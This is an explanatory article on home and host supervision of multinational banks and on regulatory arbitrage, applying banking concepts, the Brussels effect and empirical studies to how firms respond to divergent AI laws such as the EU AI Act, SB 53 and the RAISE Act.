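# Overlapping supervisors and regulatory arbitrage for AI in multinational firms

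## Who supervises a multinational firm, and what is regulatory arbitrage?

A multinational firm does business in several countries through offices and companies that one parent controls. Each country has its own rules and its own supervisors, the public authorities that monitor and examine firms to check whether they follow the rules and stay sound. Banks have worked under this arrangement for decades. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) are starting to face it too, because the European Union and several US states have passed AI laws that differ in what they require and whom they cover. A firm with several supervisors can sometimes influence which rules apply to it, and regulatory arbitrage is one way to do this. Most of the vocabulary for describing this comes from banking.

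### One bank, three supervisors

Calder, an invented bank, has its head office in New York. Its German business, in Frankfurt, is a *subsidiary*, a separate company that the parent owns and that holds its own banking licence under the law of the country where it is based. Its Singapore office is a *branch*, which is legally part of the parent company.

Calder's *home supervisor* is the authority of the country where the group has its head office, in this case the US Federal Reserve. Its *host supervisors* are the authorities of the other countries where it operates. In Singapore that is the Monetary Authority of Singapore. In Frankfurt it is the European Central Bank (ECB) if the subsidiary is large, since the ECB directly supervises the euro area's bigger banks and leaves most smaller banks to national authorities.

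Each authority's responsibilities depend on the legal form of the office. The Singapore branch is not a separate company, so if it makes a bad loan, the New York bank bears the loss directly. The home supervisor is therefore mainly responsible for a branch's solvency (whether the bank has enough capital to absorb its losses) under the Basel Committee's *Consolidated supervision* (2026), a chapter of guidelines from the international body that sets standards for bank supervision. The host supervisor has primary responsibility for the branch's liquidity (its ability to pay what falls due) because it knows the local market. For the Frankfurt subsidiary, the host supervisor again leads on liquidity but also shares responsibility for solvency with the home supervisor.

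On top of this, the Federal Reserve carries out *consolidated supervision*, in which one authority supervises the whole group, across all its companies and countries. This avoids counting the same capital twice. Suppose Calder's parent has $10 billion of capital and puts $2 billion of it into the Frankfurt company. Two supervisors who each looked at one company would count $12 billion between them, though outside investors put in only $10 billion. Consolidated supervision also lets one authority see all the group's risks, whichever office has them on its books.

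The host supervisors have no such view. The ECB can examine the Frankfurt company closely, but it depends largely on the Federal Reserve for information about the parent. Home and host supervisors of a large bank usually share such information in a standing group called a *supervisory college*. According to the Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026), these groups are generally not meant to make decisions.

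Calder chose this structure, and a different one would have put it under a different supervisor. If it had opened a branch in Frankfurt, the German authority would have supervised that branch under German rules. In *Gaming the rules or ruling the game?*, Nouy (2017), who then chaired the ECB's supervisory board, pointed out that national authorities supervised the branches of banks from outside the EU, which still left room to exploit differences between countries' rules within the euro area.

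### The AI rules in outline

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk: banned practices, high-risk uses, uses that require disclosure, and the many other uses that carry no new duties. Credit scoring is high-risk, and the European Commission says such systems must meet requirements on risk assessment, logging, documentation and human oversight from 2 December 2027. Providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and underlie products such as chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025, with heavier ones for models that may pose systemic risks.

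California and New York regulate *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

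Financial supervisors have mostly relied on guidance, which sets out what examiners expect of a bank, usually without creating a new legal duty. The Federal Reserve has had guidance since 2011 on *model risk management*, a bank's process for testing, approving and monitoring the models it relies on. In 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published principles for the use of AI in finance.

### What a rule attaches to

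A firm may be able to change which rule applies to an activity by moving it, depending on whether the rule attaches to the legal entity, the place of the activity, or the market served.

Capital rules for banks attach to legal entities. If Calder makes a loan through its Frankfurt subsidiary, the loan falls under that subsidiary's capital rules. If it makes the same loan through a subsidiary elsewhere, other local rules apply, although the loan still counts toward the Federal Reserve's requirement for the whole group. Moving staff or computers doesn't change which rules apply, because they depend on which company holds the loan. California's SB 53 also applies to a legal entity, the company that trained a model or began to train it. The revenue of all affiliated companies counts toward the law's threshold for large developers, so a developer cannot get below it by splitting into several companies.

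Other rules depend on where something happens. Until 2011, US law barred banks from paying interest on businesses' checking accounts, but the ban did not cover deposits abroad. So at the end of each working day, banks swept their customers' spare balances into a branch in the Bahamas or the Cayman Islands, paid interest on them overnight, and moved the money back the next day. Many of these branches had no real management on site, and the Basel Committee likens them to "brass plates". The islands were also convenient because they are in the same time zone as New York.

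A rule can also depend on the market served, in which case the firm's location hardly matters. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers a company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is established, and a company outside the EU if its system's output is used inside the EU. Suppose Calder builds a credit-scoring tool in New York, runs it on servers in Singapore and uses it on loan applicants in Munich. The Act would apply wherever Calder put its engineers and servers, unless it stopped scoring people in the EU.

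### What counts as regulatory arbitrage

*Regulatory arbitrage* means placing or restructuring an activity so that a weaker rule or supervisor applies, while its substance and risk stay much the same. The overnight accounts are a clear example, because a different rule applied at midnight than at noon, although the customer, the bank and the money were the same.

Definitions of regulatory arbitrage differ. The legal scholar Victor Fleischer, in an abstract posted on TaxProf Blog as *Fleischer: Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), described it as exploiting a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. Nouy defined it from the supervisor's side, as reducing the impact of regulation without a matching reduction in risk. She also used the term for shifting business to less regulated parts of the financial system and for exploiting loopholes within a single rulebook, but the kind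 relevant to a multinational firm is arbitrage between countries.

In ordinary financial arbitrage, when the same thing sells at two prices, traders buy it at the lower price and sell it at the higher one until the gap closes. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that trading does not close a gap created by regulation. In his example, a bank that holds a share worth $100 must set aside extra capital, which costs it 1% of the share's value. A derivative with the same economic effect carries a charge of only 0.5%, so the same position costs $101 in one form and $100.50 in the other. Only a change in the rule can remove the 50-cent difference, so the opportunity for regulatory arbitrage remains however much traders use it.

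Several constraints keep firms from engaging in regulatory arbitrage constantly. *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) lists those Fleischer identified: legal limits, transaction costs, professional and ethical restraint, and politics.

### Four things it is not

Regulatory arbitrage differs from breaking the law. If Calder books a loan in a country with looser rules and reports it accurately, that may be arbitrage, but falsifying the records of where the loan is booked is an offence. The Florence School of Banking and Finance describes arbitrage as "not necessarily illegal", which seems about right. Partnoy objects to the stronger phrase "perfectly legal", common among legal scholars, because he thinks it ends the discussion too early. He would also ask whether the people behind a transaction reasonably believed that it deserved the lighter treatment.

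Firms also move to lightly regulated countries for wages, engineers, electricity and customers, so not every such move is arbitrage. The natural test is whether the firm would have made the same move if the rules had been identical, but this is hard for outsiders to judge because a firm can have several motives at once. *Do Multinational Banks Engage in Regulatory Arbitrage through Their Loan Location Decisions?*, a Center for Global Development study of where multinational banks book their shares of large international loans, found both regulatory and other motives. Banks avoided countries with strict capital rules, but they also preferred the borrower's own country, or one that specialised in the borrower's industry, where they could learn more about the borrower. The rules had more influence on the choice when information was easy to get, as with borrowers that had a credit rating.

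The same caution applies to claims about AI. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move development to places with fewer restrictions. That is possible, but the essay gives no example of a developer doing so, and opening a laboratory abroad would not by itself show that a developer wanted to avoid the rules.

Another response is *market splitting*, in which the firm offers different versions of a product, or withholds it, according to each country's rules. If Calder has a loan officer review every AI decision in Frankfurt but lets the software decide alone in Singapore, German applicants still get all the protections EU law requires, and Singaporean applicants get what their own authorities ask for. One may dislike the result, but each activity still falls under the rule meant for it.

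Finally, a government may choose light rules on purpose, which is different from arbitrage by a firm. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025), in *Supervisory arbitrage and real effects*, found that businesses can benefit from the lending that flows in when banks face closer scrutiny elsewhere. They suggest that such gains may help explain why some countries keep looser standards. When firms shift business to countries with lighter rules, the countries that lose it may relax their own rules to win it back, which is called a race to the bottom.

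### When the rules match and the supervisors do not

Beck and colleagues distinguish regulation, the rules themselves, from supervision, the monitoring and examination that make firms comply. *Supervisory arbitrage* occurs when two countries have similar written rules and a firm places its activity in the one that enforces them less strictly.

Such differences arise even inside one legal system. When the ECB took over supervision of large euro-area banks, national authorities continued to supervise the others. *Supranational supervision*, a study of that change, found that banks under the central supervisor had to hold more capital against loans to the same firm than banks under a local supervisor. It also found that local supervisors had been more lenient with larger banks. Such differences make supervisory arbitrage possible, but they do not prove that anyone moved business to take advantage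 of them. They may matter a good deal for AI, because much of what bank supervisors expect is set out in guidance, which leaves much to the examiner's judgment.

The opposite course is *levelling up*, in which a firm takes the strictest standard that binds any part of the group and applies it to the whole group. Calder would level up if it gave loan applicants in New York and Singapore the same human review it owes applicants in Frankfurt.

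### Two hard cases

Suppose Calder first pilots an AI lending tool in a country with no rules on AI in lending, then brings it to Frankfurt. The tool itself does not escape EU law, because Calder will have to meet the high-risk requirements, once they apply, when it brings the tool to Frankfurt. But the pilot may be regulatory arbitrage. Testing an unproven tool on real applicants carries its own risks, and the EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market but not testing in real-world conditions. A pilot in Frankfurt could therefore fall under the Act, while a pilot abroad on local borrowers would not.

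Whether the pilot is regulatory arbitrage depends on why Calder chose the place and what it did there. If Calder went there because its development team is there, or because it has the most applicants without a credit history there, this is ordinary relocation. If it went because nobody there would ask for documentation or human oversight, and it dropped both, the pilot is regulatory arbitrage for as long as it lasts. If it kept its Frankfurt safeguards, it gained nothing from the weaker rule, whatever its motive. Consolidated supervision helps only partly. The Federal Reserve would see the pilot's loan losses in the group's accounts, but an applicant the tool wrongly rejected causes no loss and may not appear in any supervisor's figures.

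In the other case, a developer releases a new model in most of the world but holds it back for six months in a jurisdiction with strict rules. On the definitions above, this is market splitting, although many people see it as evasion. The rule applies to products offered in that jurisdiction, and the developer stays out of the market until it is ready to comply. It has not moved any part of its business, and the customers the rule protects are not using the product.

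That verdict holds for a rule about how a chatbot treats its users, because the harm stays with the people who use it. It is less certain where the harm can cross borders. If a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, residents of the strict jurisdiction face much the same danger whether or not they can buy access to it, and during the delay the developer avoids duties that begin only with a local launch. This is close to the definition of arbitrage, even though the developer has relocated nothing. A rule that applies to the developer, rather than to the launch, leaves less of a gap. Under SB 53, a large developer that postponed a Californian launch would still have to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using the model internally.

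## When does a firm apply the strictest rule everywhere, and when does it split or move?

If Calder has a loan officer review every AI lending decision in Frankfurt, it pays salaries for the work. Extending the review to New York and Singapore would mean paying more salaries and would probably win few customers. But once Calder has documented its scoring tool for German examiners, it can use the same file in the other two cities at almost no cost. Much of the theory about how firms respond to uneven rules starts from this difference between costs a firm pays once and costs it pays again in every market.

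### From California to Brussels

In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel described the *California effect*, in which a large market with strict standards can raise standards elsewhere. The standard example is car emissions. California set tighter limits than other states, and carmakers had to meet them to sell there. Because developing a car is expensive, they then had good reason to sell the same cleaner model in other places.

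The *Brussels effect* is a similar idea on a world scale, with the EU in California's place. In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) argued that EU standards spread abroad without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. Vogel's theory already covered market size and economies of scale. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) adds what she thinks it missed and arrives at five conditions that must all hold.

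In Bradford's account, the market must be too large for firms to give up. Its government needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the institutions to enforce them. The government must also want strict rules, which in her view the United States mostly has not since the early 1990s. The rules must apply to an *inelastic* target, meaning one that can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, so a firm that wants to sell to them has to follow the rules of their market, whereas capital can go elsewhere. Bradford uses this to explain why the EU, which concentrated on consumer markets and the environment, gained more influence abroad than the US did by regulating finance. Finally, production must be *non-divisible*, meaning the firm does better with one product or practice for all its markets than with several.

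Bradford thinks non-divisibility is the main reason firms apply the strictest rule everywhere, and it has several causes. Two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the strictest competition authority can decide the matter for the whole world. A firm may find it technically hard to separate one group of users' data from another's. It may be able to make two versions of a product but lose too much in economies of scale. Or it may not want customers outside Europe to learn that it takes less care of them.

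The Brussels effect is *de facto* when firms follow EU rules where no law requires it, and *de jure* when other governments adopt EU-style laws. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study the political economy of AI regulation, give Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers as a recent *de facto* example. The difference matters to a supervisor outside the EU. If Calder extends its German safeguards to Singapore by choice, it can drop them next year, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore may have no rule to stop it.

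### What this implied for AI

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies the theory to the European Commission's draft AI Act. In its account, a firm first decides whether the EU is still worth serving under the new rule. If it stays, it then decides whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too.

They modeled the second decision as a comparison of profits outside the EU. A firm that sells the compliant product there may earn less if customers like it less, and it bears any compliance cost that grows with the number of customers. A firm that sells a separate product there avoids both, but it has to maintain two products, work out which customers get which, and document both. The fixed cost of making a compliant product doesn't affect the comparison, because a firm that stays in the EU pays it either way.

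For AI, the cost of keeping two versions depends heavily on how early in development they separate. A developer collects data, trains a model, adjusts it for a particular use (fine-tuning) and adds an interface. If the compliant and non-compliant versions separate at the interface, the second one costs little. Tesla, for example, cut back Autopilot in Europe with a software update and left it unchanged elsewhere. If the versions separate at the training data, an example of what Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking, the developer may have to train twice.

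Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident that firms would apply EU rules worldwide to medical devices and other products that EU safety law already covered. Device makers tend to sell one version worldwide, and they spend much of their development budget on safety and effectiveness studies, which they might have to repeat for a second version. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure about software that hires and manages workers. Buyers might welcome EU compliance because the field is so controversial, but firms may want to train these systems separately for each region.

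They did not expect credit scoring to follow EU rules worldwide, because national or regional companies do most of it and the rules already differ from country to country. They had similar doubts about policing, border control and the supply of water and electricity, because those markets are local. They also expected the Act's bans to have little effect outside the EU, since a firm can stop offering a banned product in the EU and change nothing elsewhere. Firms can easily switch a chatbot's notice that it is not a person on and off by location, so they expected such notices to spread only if customers came to see them as a mark of honesty.

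Siegmann and Anderljung expected the choice for general-purpose models to depend on how much of a model's development would have to change. A developer that can satisfy the EU by fine-tuning a finished model or filtering its output can keep two versions cheaply. If it has to change the original training, one compliant model for the whole world becomes more attractive. In 2022 legislators had not yet decided whether to impose any duties for such models, but the final Act did. They also noted that a developer could avoid the choice by restricting how customers use its model. OpenAI's guidelines barred customers from using GPT-3 to help decide who gets credit, a job or housing, which ruled out several uses that the draft classed as high-risk.

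A firm may also apply one rule everywhere for some duties but not for others. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that EU rules on documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were fairly likely to spread, because a firm does most of that work once. Human oversight is less likely to spread, because it can require more staff as the number of decisions grows. Rules on training data could spread, because cleaning a dataset happens early and is expensive to do twice. But if the EU required data that represented Europeans, firms would need separate versions.

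These forecasts were tentative and concerned a draft. Nobody can check most of them against what firms do, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet.

### A small model of the choice

Suppose a firm would earn S a year in a strict market and L in a lax one, before compliance costs. A compliant version costs F a year. If the firm sells that version in the lax market too, it loses a share k of its profit there, because customers like it less or it costs more to run. Keeping two versions costs D.

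The firm could also serve the strict market from a company in the lax country and ignore the strict rule. It then saves F and D, but with probability p the authority catches it and imposes a penalty P.

This example uses S = 150, L = 400, D = 20 and P = 300, in millions of dollars. F is 30 in the first two columns of results and 140 in the last.

| Choice | Yearly profit | k = 3%, F = 30 | k = 20%, F = 30 | k = 20%, F = 140 |
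|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level up | S + (1 − k)L − F | 508 | 440 | 330 |
| Split | S + L − F − D | 500 | 500 | 390 |
| Leave the strict market | L | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Serve it from a lax entity, p = 5% | S + L − pP | 535 | 535 | 535 |
| Serve it from a lax entity, p = 20% | S + L − pP | 490 | 490 | 490 |

If we leave the lax entity aside for now, levelling up costs the firm kL in the lax market, and splitting costs it D. The two costs are equal when k is 5%. When k is 3%, the firm levels up, because that yields 508 and splitting yields 500. When k is 20%, it splits, because levelling up then yields only 440 and splitting still yields 500.

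A large strict market gives a firm a reason to stay and comply there, but no reason to apply the rule elsewhere. A larger lax market makes applying the strict rule everywhere less attractive, because the same percentage loss applies to more profit. The strict market's size, the first of Bradford's conditions, therefore mostly determines whether the firm stays, while non-divisibility determines whether a firm that stays applies the strict rule everywhere or splits.

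The firm leaves when the cheaper way of complying costs more than the strict market brings in. In the last column, splitting costs 160 and the strict market brings in 150, so the firm earns 400 by leaving and 390 by splitting. Small firms reach this point sooner, because F and D don't shrink in proportion to sales. A firm one-tenth the size, with the costs of the first column, would earn 40 by leaving, about 24 by levelling up and 5 by splitting. A ProMarket essay on fragmented AI markets likewise argues that divergent rules hurt small firms the most, and that perhaps only large ones can afford to be present everywhere.

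If the firm can again use the lax entity, it earns 535 at a 5% chance of detection, more than from any other choice in the table. At 20% it earns 490, less than it can earn by complying in either of the first two cases. The break-even chance of detection is 14% when k is 3% and about 17% when k is 20%. When F is 140, the authority would have to catch the firm half the time before leaving became the better choice, so an expensive rule needs much stronger enforcement than a cheap one.

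What P measures depends on the rule. For a firm that ignored the EU AI Act from abroad, it would be a fine. For a bank that lawfully booked a loan through another entity, it is the bank's loss if a supervisor objects and makes it undo the arrangement.

### A test with cookie banners

Websites offer a rare chance to watch many firms make this choice at once. EU law requires a site to get consent before it tracks visitors for advertising, and most sites ask with a cookie banner. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited popular websites from servers in ten countries, including Germany and Spain, and recorded the banners and the connections to tracking companies. They could compare 420 globally popular sites across all ten countries.

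Of these sites, 119 showed a banner in every country and 97 showed none anywhere. Another 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain, and 39 showed one in those two and one other country, most often the US or Brazil. So applying the strictest rule everywhere and splitting by country were about equally common, at least for banners. The 119 may overstate the Brussels effect, because privacy laws in all ten countries generally require some kind of notice, so some of these sites may just be following local law.

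The tracking itself differed more. On average, the 420 sites made 50.5% fewer tracker connections when visited from the two EU countries. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects people in the EU and does much less for everyone else.

This is roughly what the model predicts. k is small for banners, which cost little to show everywhere, and large for reduced tracking, which lowers advertising revenue. D is also small, because consent-management companies sell software that adjusts a site to the visitor's location. Nearly a quarter of the visits connected to the location service of one such company, OneTrust.

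Privacy rights that people must request seem to have spread further. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis that found that 58% of popular websites offered US users the right both to delete their data and to take it elsewhere. Presumably few people use these rights, so extending them costs a site little.

The figures also reflect differences in enforcement. South Korean law, like EU law, requires consent in advance. Of the sites most popular in South Korea, 75.9% connected to at least one tracker, but only 1.8% showed a banner. Yu and colleagues class South Korea's enforcement as medium, with occasional cases against large companies, and the EU's as high.

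### What the model leaves out

In the model, k is a fixed loss, but in practice it depends partly on reputation and can be negative. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, buyers in Australia and New Zealand take the EU's CE safety mark as a sign of quality, so a compliant product may sell better there than a non-compliant one. Critics can also punish a firm for keeping two standards, as Nestlé found when it sold more hazardous products in some developing countries. k also depends on what rivals do, because if every large firm in a market adopts the strict standard, none loses customers to a laxer competitor. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that this may be why the big platforms applied the EU's code on hate speech worldwide.

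Liability is also missing. Suppose Calder's German risk checks show that its scoring tool rejects too many applicants from one group. A US court might later ask why Calder did nothing about the same tool in New York, which gives the firm a reason to fix it everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung speculate that some firms would instead make their products different enough that a fault found in Europe would not be evidence of a fault in the version sold elsewhere.

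The model also assumes that a product that satisfies the strict market is legal in the lax one. If two countries make incompatible demands, such as each requiring that its data stay within its borders, the firm has to split regardless of k. A firm that already keeps separate versions for other reasons will also split, even when k is small, because its D is close to zero. Calder may well be in this position with credit scoring if it already uses different credit records in each country.

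The most serious omission is probably supervisors' reactions. Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a game in which a government first decides whether to regulate, and firms then decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad, and firms can still withdraw. The government therefore partly chooses p and P. A firm that earns 535 from a lax entity this year can't count on the same next year, especially if its rivals copy it and the authority notices how much business has left. However, some governments tolerate evasion because they lack the technical staff or the political will to stop it.

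### Governments copy strict rules, and undercut them

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways a government may come to copy a strict foreign law. The government may think the law is a good template. The EU may promote its approach in international bodies that write technical standards. Firms that already comply may lobby for the same law at home, so that local competitors bear the cost too. Or the EU may make trade or data transfers easier for countries with similar rules. Such lobbying has often spread Californian and US rules, but Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU law that had spread this way, a scheme for environmental management.

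The EU's influence on AI law elsewhere has been mixed so far. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, notes that US lawyers saw the EU's influence in Colorado's AI law and that a Brazilian bill followed the EU framework. South Korea and Japan put more weight on innovation and avoided some of the stricter duties, and China largely developed its own approach. Bologa, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, adds that Norway was adopting the AI Act while Switzerland preferred to adjust its existing laws. Norway adopts much of the EU's single-market law anyway, so it is weak evidence of the Act's appeal. Similar laws also aren't always copies of the EU's, since California required some bots to identify themselves in 2018, before the EU had drafted its own rule.

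Almada expects the AI Act to have less influence than the EU's data protection law because many countries lack the expertise to apply the Act, and some want their own rules as a matter of sovereignty. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) sets out an alternative in which the Act is one approach among several and regulators cooperate more.

Governments may also offer lighter rules to attract firms. Lancieri and colleagues read the US executive order of January 2025, which withdrew several earlier AI safety measures, as such an offer. They think it puts pressure on countries with stricter rules and makes fragmentation more likely than a Brussels effect, at least in the short to medium term. In the underlying article, *AI regulation* (2025), they argue that governments and firms will have to trade off the risks of arbitrage and fragmentation.

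An example with invented numbers shows how a race to the bottom works. Two countries with strict rules each host half of an industry, and each half is worth 25 to its host. If one country relaxes its rules, the whole industry moves there and is worth 50. Light rules also cause harm that crosses borders and costs each country 20, so the country that relaxed now has 30, up from 25, and the other has −20. If the other country relaxes too, it wins back its half of the industry and rises to 5. Both countries end at 5, down from 25, and neither gains by returning to strict rules on its own.

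The result depends on the whole industry moving. If only a fifth of the other country's firms moved, the country that relaxed its rules would gain 5 in business and lose 20 to the harm, so it would do better to keep them. Many firms may stay where they are even if another country has looser rules. Bradford points out that companies sometimes choose a stricter regime to show investors and customers that they can be trusted, for example by listing their shares on an exchange with tougher reporting rules. Clear rules and competent authorities also make it easier to plan. But she doesn't estimate how often these advantages outweigh a lower compliance bill.

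Bradford presents the Brussels effect as an answer to the race to the bottom, since firms that want uniform production raise their standards. But the two theories seem to be mostly about different rules.

A firm must follow the product rules where its customers live even if the rules at home are lighter, so it gains little by moving abroad. Bologa's warning that capital and talent may move to more permissive countries therefore applies more to where firms invest and test than to what they may sell in Europe. Governments have more to gain from competing for firms that can escape a rule by moving and still keep their customers, as banks can with capital rules. Money crosses borders more easily than almost anything else, so banks are the firms one would most expect to move.

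## Have multinational banks moved risk to countries with weaker rules?

Multinational banks shifted business toward countries with weaker rules, at least until the 2008 financial crisis. It is less clear how much risk moved with that business, and some evidence suggests the shift did little harm.

Economists could not properly test whether banks move risk to countries with weaker rules until someone had measured the rules. As Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) explain in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine ran worldwide surveys in which regulators answered more than 300 questions about their own countries' rules, then built indexes of strictness from the answers. The index of activity restrictions measures how far a country keeps banks out of securities, insurance and real estate. The capital index measures how strictly a country defines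 and verifies a bank's capital, not how much capital it requires. The index of supervisory power counts the steps a supervisor may legally take, such as replacing a bank's managers or stopping its dividends. The main studies of arbitrage by banks all use some of these indexes, and most report results for a difference of one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a country and the average.

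### Lending grew faster where rules were lighter

Houston and colleagues used Bank for International Settlements (BIS) data on how much borrowers in 120 countries owed to banks from 26 mostly rich countries between 1996 and 2007. They modelled how the yearly growth of these claims depended on the rules in both the banks' home countries and the borrowers' countries. They controlled for distance, language, income, legal quality and any lasting feature of either country.

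The average claim grew by 2.9% a year. Growth was about 1.05 percentage points higher when the banks' home country had capital rules one standard deviation stricter, and 0.77 points lower when the borrowers' country had the stricter rules. For supervisory power, the corresponding figures were 1.29 points higher and 1.15 points lower. Ordinary differences in rules and supervisory power were therefore associated with changes of between a quarter and nearly a half in the growth rate.

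Causation could also run the other way, since a government may tighten its rules when foreign money floods in. Houston and colleagues addressed this with instrumental variables. They predicted each country's rules from features such as its latitude and ethnic diversity, which should have no direct effect on bank lending, and the results held when they used the predicted rules in place of the real ones. Latitude may still affect lending in ways other than through bank rules, although the model controls for income and legal quality. Houston and colleagues also dropped the most extreme yearly changes, about 6% of the sample, so a sudden rush into a country that had just loosened its rules may be missing from the data.

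*Regulatory Arbitrage and Loan Location Decisions by Multinational Banks* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Horváth and Huizinga, 2023) points out a more basic limit of the BIS figures, which record the bank's nationality and the borrower's country but not which office made the loan. If Calder lends to a company in Brazil, the figures show an American claim on Brazil whether its New York office or a Brazilian subsidiary made the loan. Brazil's capital rules apply only to the subsidiary. Faster growth in lending to a lightly regulated country is therefore not necessarily arbitrage, because the home country's rules may have applied to the loans all along.

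Temesvary (2015), in *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows*, distinguished loans made through local subsidiaries from loans made directly from home. She used reports that 82 US banks filed with their regulators on their business in 82 countries from 2003 to 2013. The banks were more likely to enter countries with looser capital and disclosure rules than the United States. Where the host country had more powerful supervisors, they lent less through local subsidiaries and more directly from home.

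That switch fits the definition of arbitrage better than a change in where the borrowers are. If Calder stops lending to a Munich manufacturer through its Frankfurt subsidiary and lends to it from New York instead, the borrower and the risk are the same, but the loan is beyond the host supervisor's reach. A bank can do this without moving to a country with lax rules, as long as it finds its own supervisor easier to deal with than the host's.

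Temesvary's data leave out smaller positions, because banks had to report a country only if it accounted for more than 1% of their assets or 20% of their capital. Her results on activity restrictions are also hard to interpret, because she writes in the introduction that banks preferred to enter countries with fewer restrictions, but also that they were more likely to set up in countries with strict ones. Her findings on capital rules and disclosure don't have this inconsistency.

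### Where banks put their subsidiaries and their loans

A subsidiary falls under the host country's rules, so its location is a more direct sign of arbitrage than the flow of money. In *Foreign Investment, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Risk of U.S. Banking Organizations*, Frame, Mihov and Sanz (2020) traced 8,194 foreign subsidiaries of 135 US banking groups from 1995 to 2013. They compared countries for the same group in the same year, so differences between groups could not explain the results.

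On average, a group had a 7.0% chance of having a subsidiary in any given country. The chance was 1.2 percentage points higher where regulation and supervision were one standard deviation weaker. When Frame and colleagues tested each index separately, activity restrictions had the largest effect, at 1.2 points, compared with 0.7 for supervisory power and 0.5 for capital rules.

The paper also covers branches, which answer mainly to the home country's rules. If banks chose lightly regulated countries for some other reason, such as good business prospects, their branches should have followed the same pattern as their subsidiaries. But the pattern for branches was weak and depended entirely on Great Britain. This comparison is probably the paper's best evidence that the rules themselves influenced where banks put their subsidiaries.

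The most careful test of where banks book loans is a study by Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues, published by the Center for Global Development. They examined *syndicated loans*, which are large loans shared by several banks. Their data cover 214,230 loan shares taken by 42 multinational banking groups between 1999 and 2014. For each share, they compared the country the group used with the other countries where it had a bank that could have made the loan. The borrower, group and loan are the same for every country compared, so differences between borrowers cannot explain the choice.

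Capital rules one standard deviation stricter reduced a country's odds of getting a group's loan by 20.7%. The average country on a group's list had about an 18% chance, which a cut of that size would lower to 15%. The effect was larger for groups with little capital to spare and for loans to riskier borrowers, which makes sense because capital rules cost most when a bank is close to its limit or when a loan requires a lot of capital.

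The average covers two periods with different results: Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues found arbitrage between 1999 and 2006 but none between 2007 and 2014. Their estimate for the earlier period implies that the same difference in capital rules reduced the odds that banks would choose a country by about 43%. From 2008 to 2010, banks even preferred countries with stricter rules.

Capital rules differed about as much between countries after the crisis as before it, but two other things had changed. Banks held more capital, so they gained less from looser rules, and their home countries had on average 43% more supervisory staff, which presumably made arbitrage easier to catch. Both explanations fitted the data at first. When the economists allowed for each country's lasting attractions, the effect of capital held up and the effect of staffing mostly disappeared. The capital explanation is therefore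 safer, and it implies that arbitrage could return if banks ran their capital down again.

This kind of arbitrage was a small part of the market even at its peak in 2000, when banks made about 8% of cross-border syndicated lending through subsidiaries in countries with looser capital rules than at home. However, the data cover only lending offices in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, so the study leaves out the Cayman Islands and most other offshore centres.

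### Did banks take more risk abroad?

To tell whether banks moved risk, researchers have to look at whom the banks lent to or how the banks themselves fared. Evidence about location isn't enough, because a bank can book a safe loan in a country with weak rules.

*When the cat's away the mice will play* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2013) studied borrowers in central and eastern Europe, where foreign banks controlled around 80% of banking assets by 2008. *Does Regulation at Home Affect Bank Risk-Taking Abroad?* (Popov, 2012), a short account of the research, sets out three possibilities. The parent bank's home rules might make no difference, because subsidiaries follow the host country's rules. Strict home rules might make a bank more cautious abroad as well. Or a bank that cannot take risks at home might look for them elsewhere.

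In the Czech Republic, for example, the three main banks belonged to parents in Austria, Belgium and France. All three had to follow Czech rules, but their parents faced different rules at home. If firms in a town where the Belgian-owned bank dominates can borrow more easily than similar firms in a town where the Austrian-owned bank dominates, Czech regulation can't be the reason. Ongena and colleagues made such comparisons across 1,976 localities in 16 countries, covering 155 banks and 9,613 firms.

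They measured a firm's risk by whether an outside auditor had checked its accounts. A bank knows less about a firm with unaudited accounts, and Popov adds that such firms are probably more likely to default. A bank that is relatively willing to lend to them has looser standards.

Ongena and colleagues found that banks facing tighter activity restrictions at home lent more loosely abroad. The same was true, to a lesser degree, of banks facing higher capital requirements. But banks protected from new competitors by barriers to entry at home lent more cautiously abroad. One explanation is that a bank with a sheltered, profitable business at home has a lot to lose from bad loans, while a bank barred from profitable sidelines has less to lose and more reason to look for income elsewhere. Stricter rules at home therefore do not always go with riskier lending abroad.

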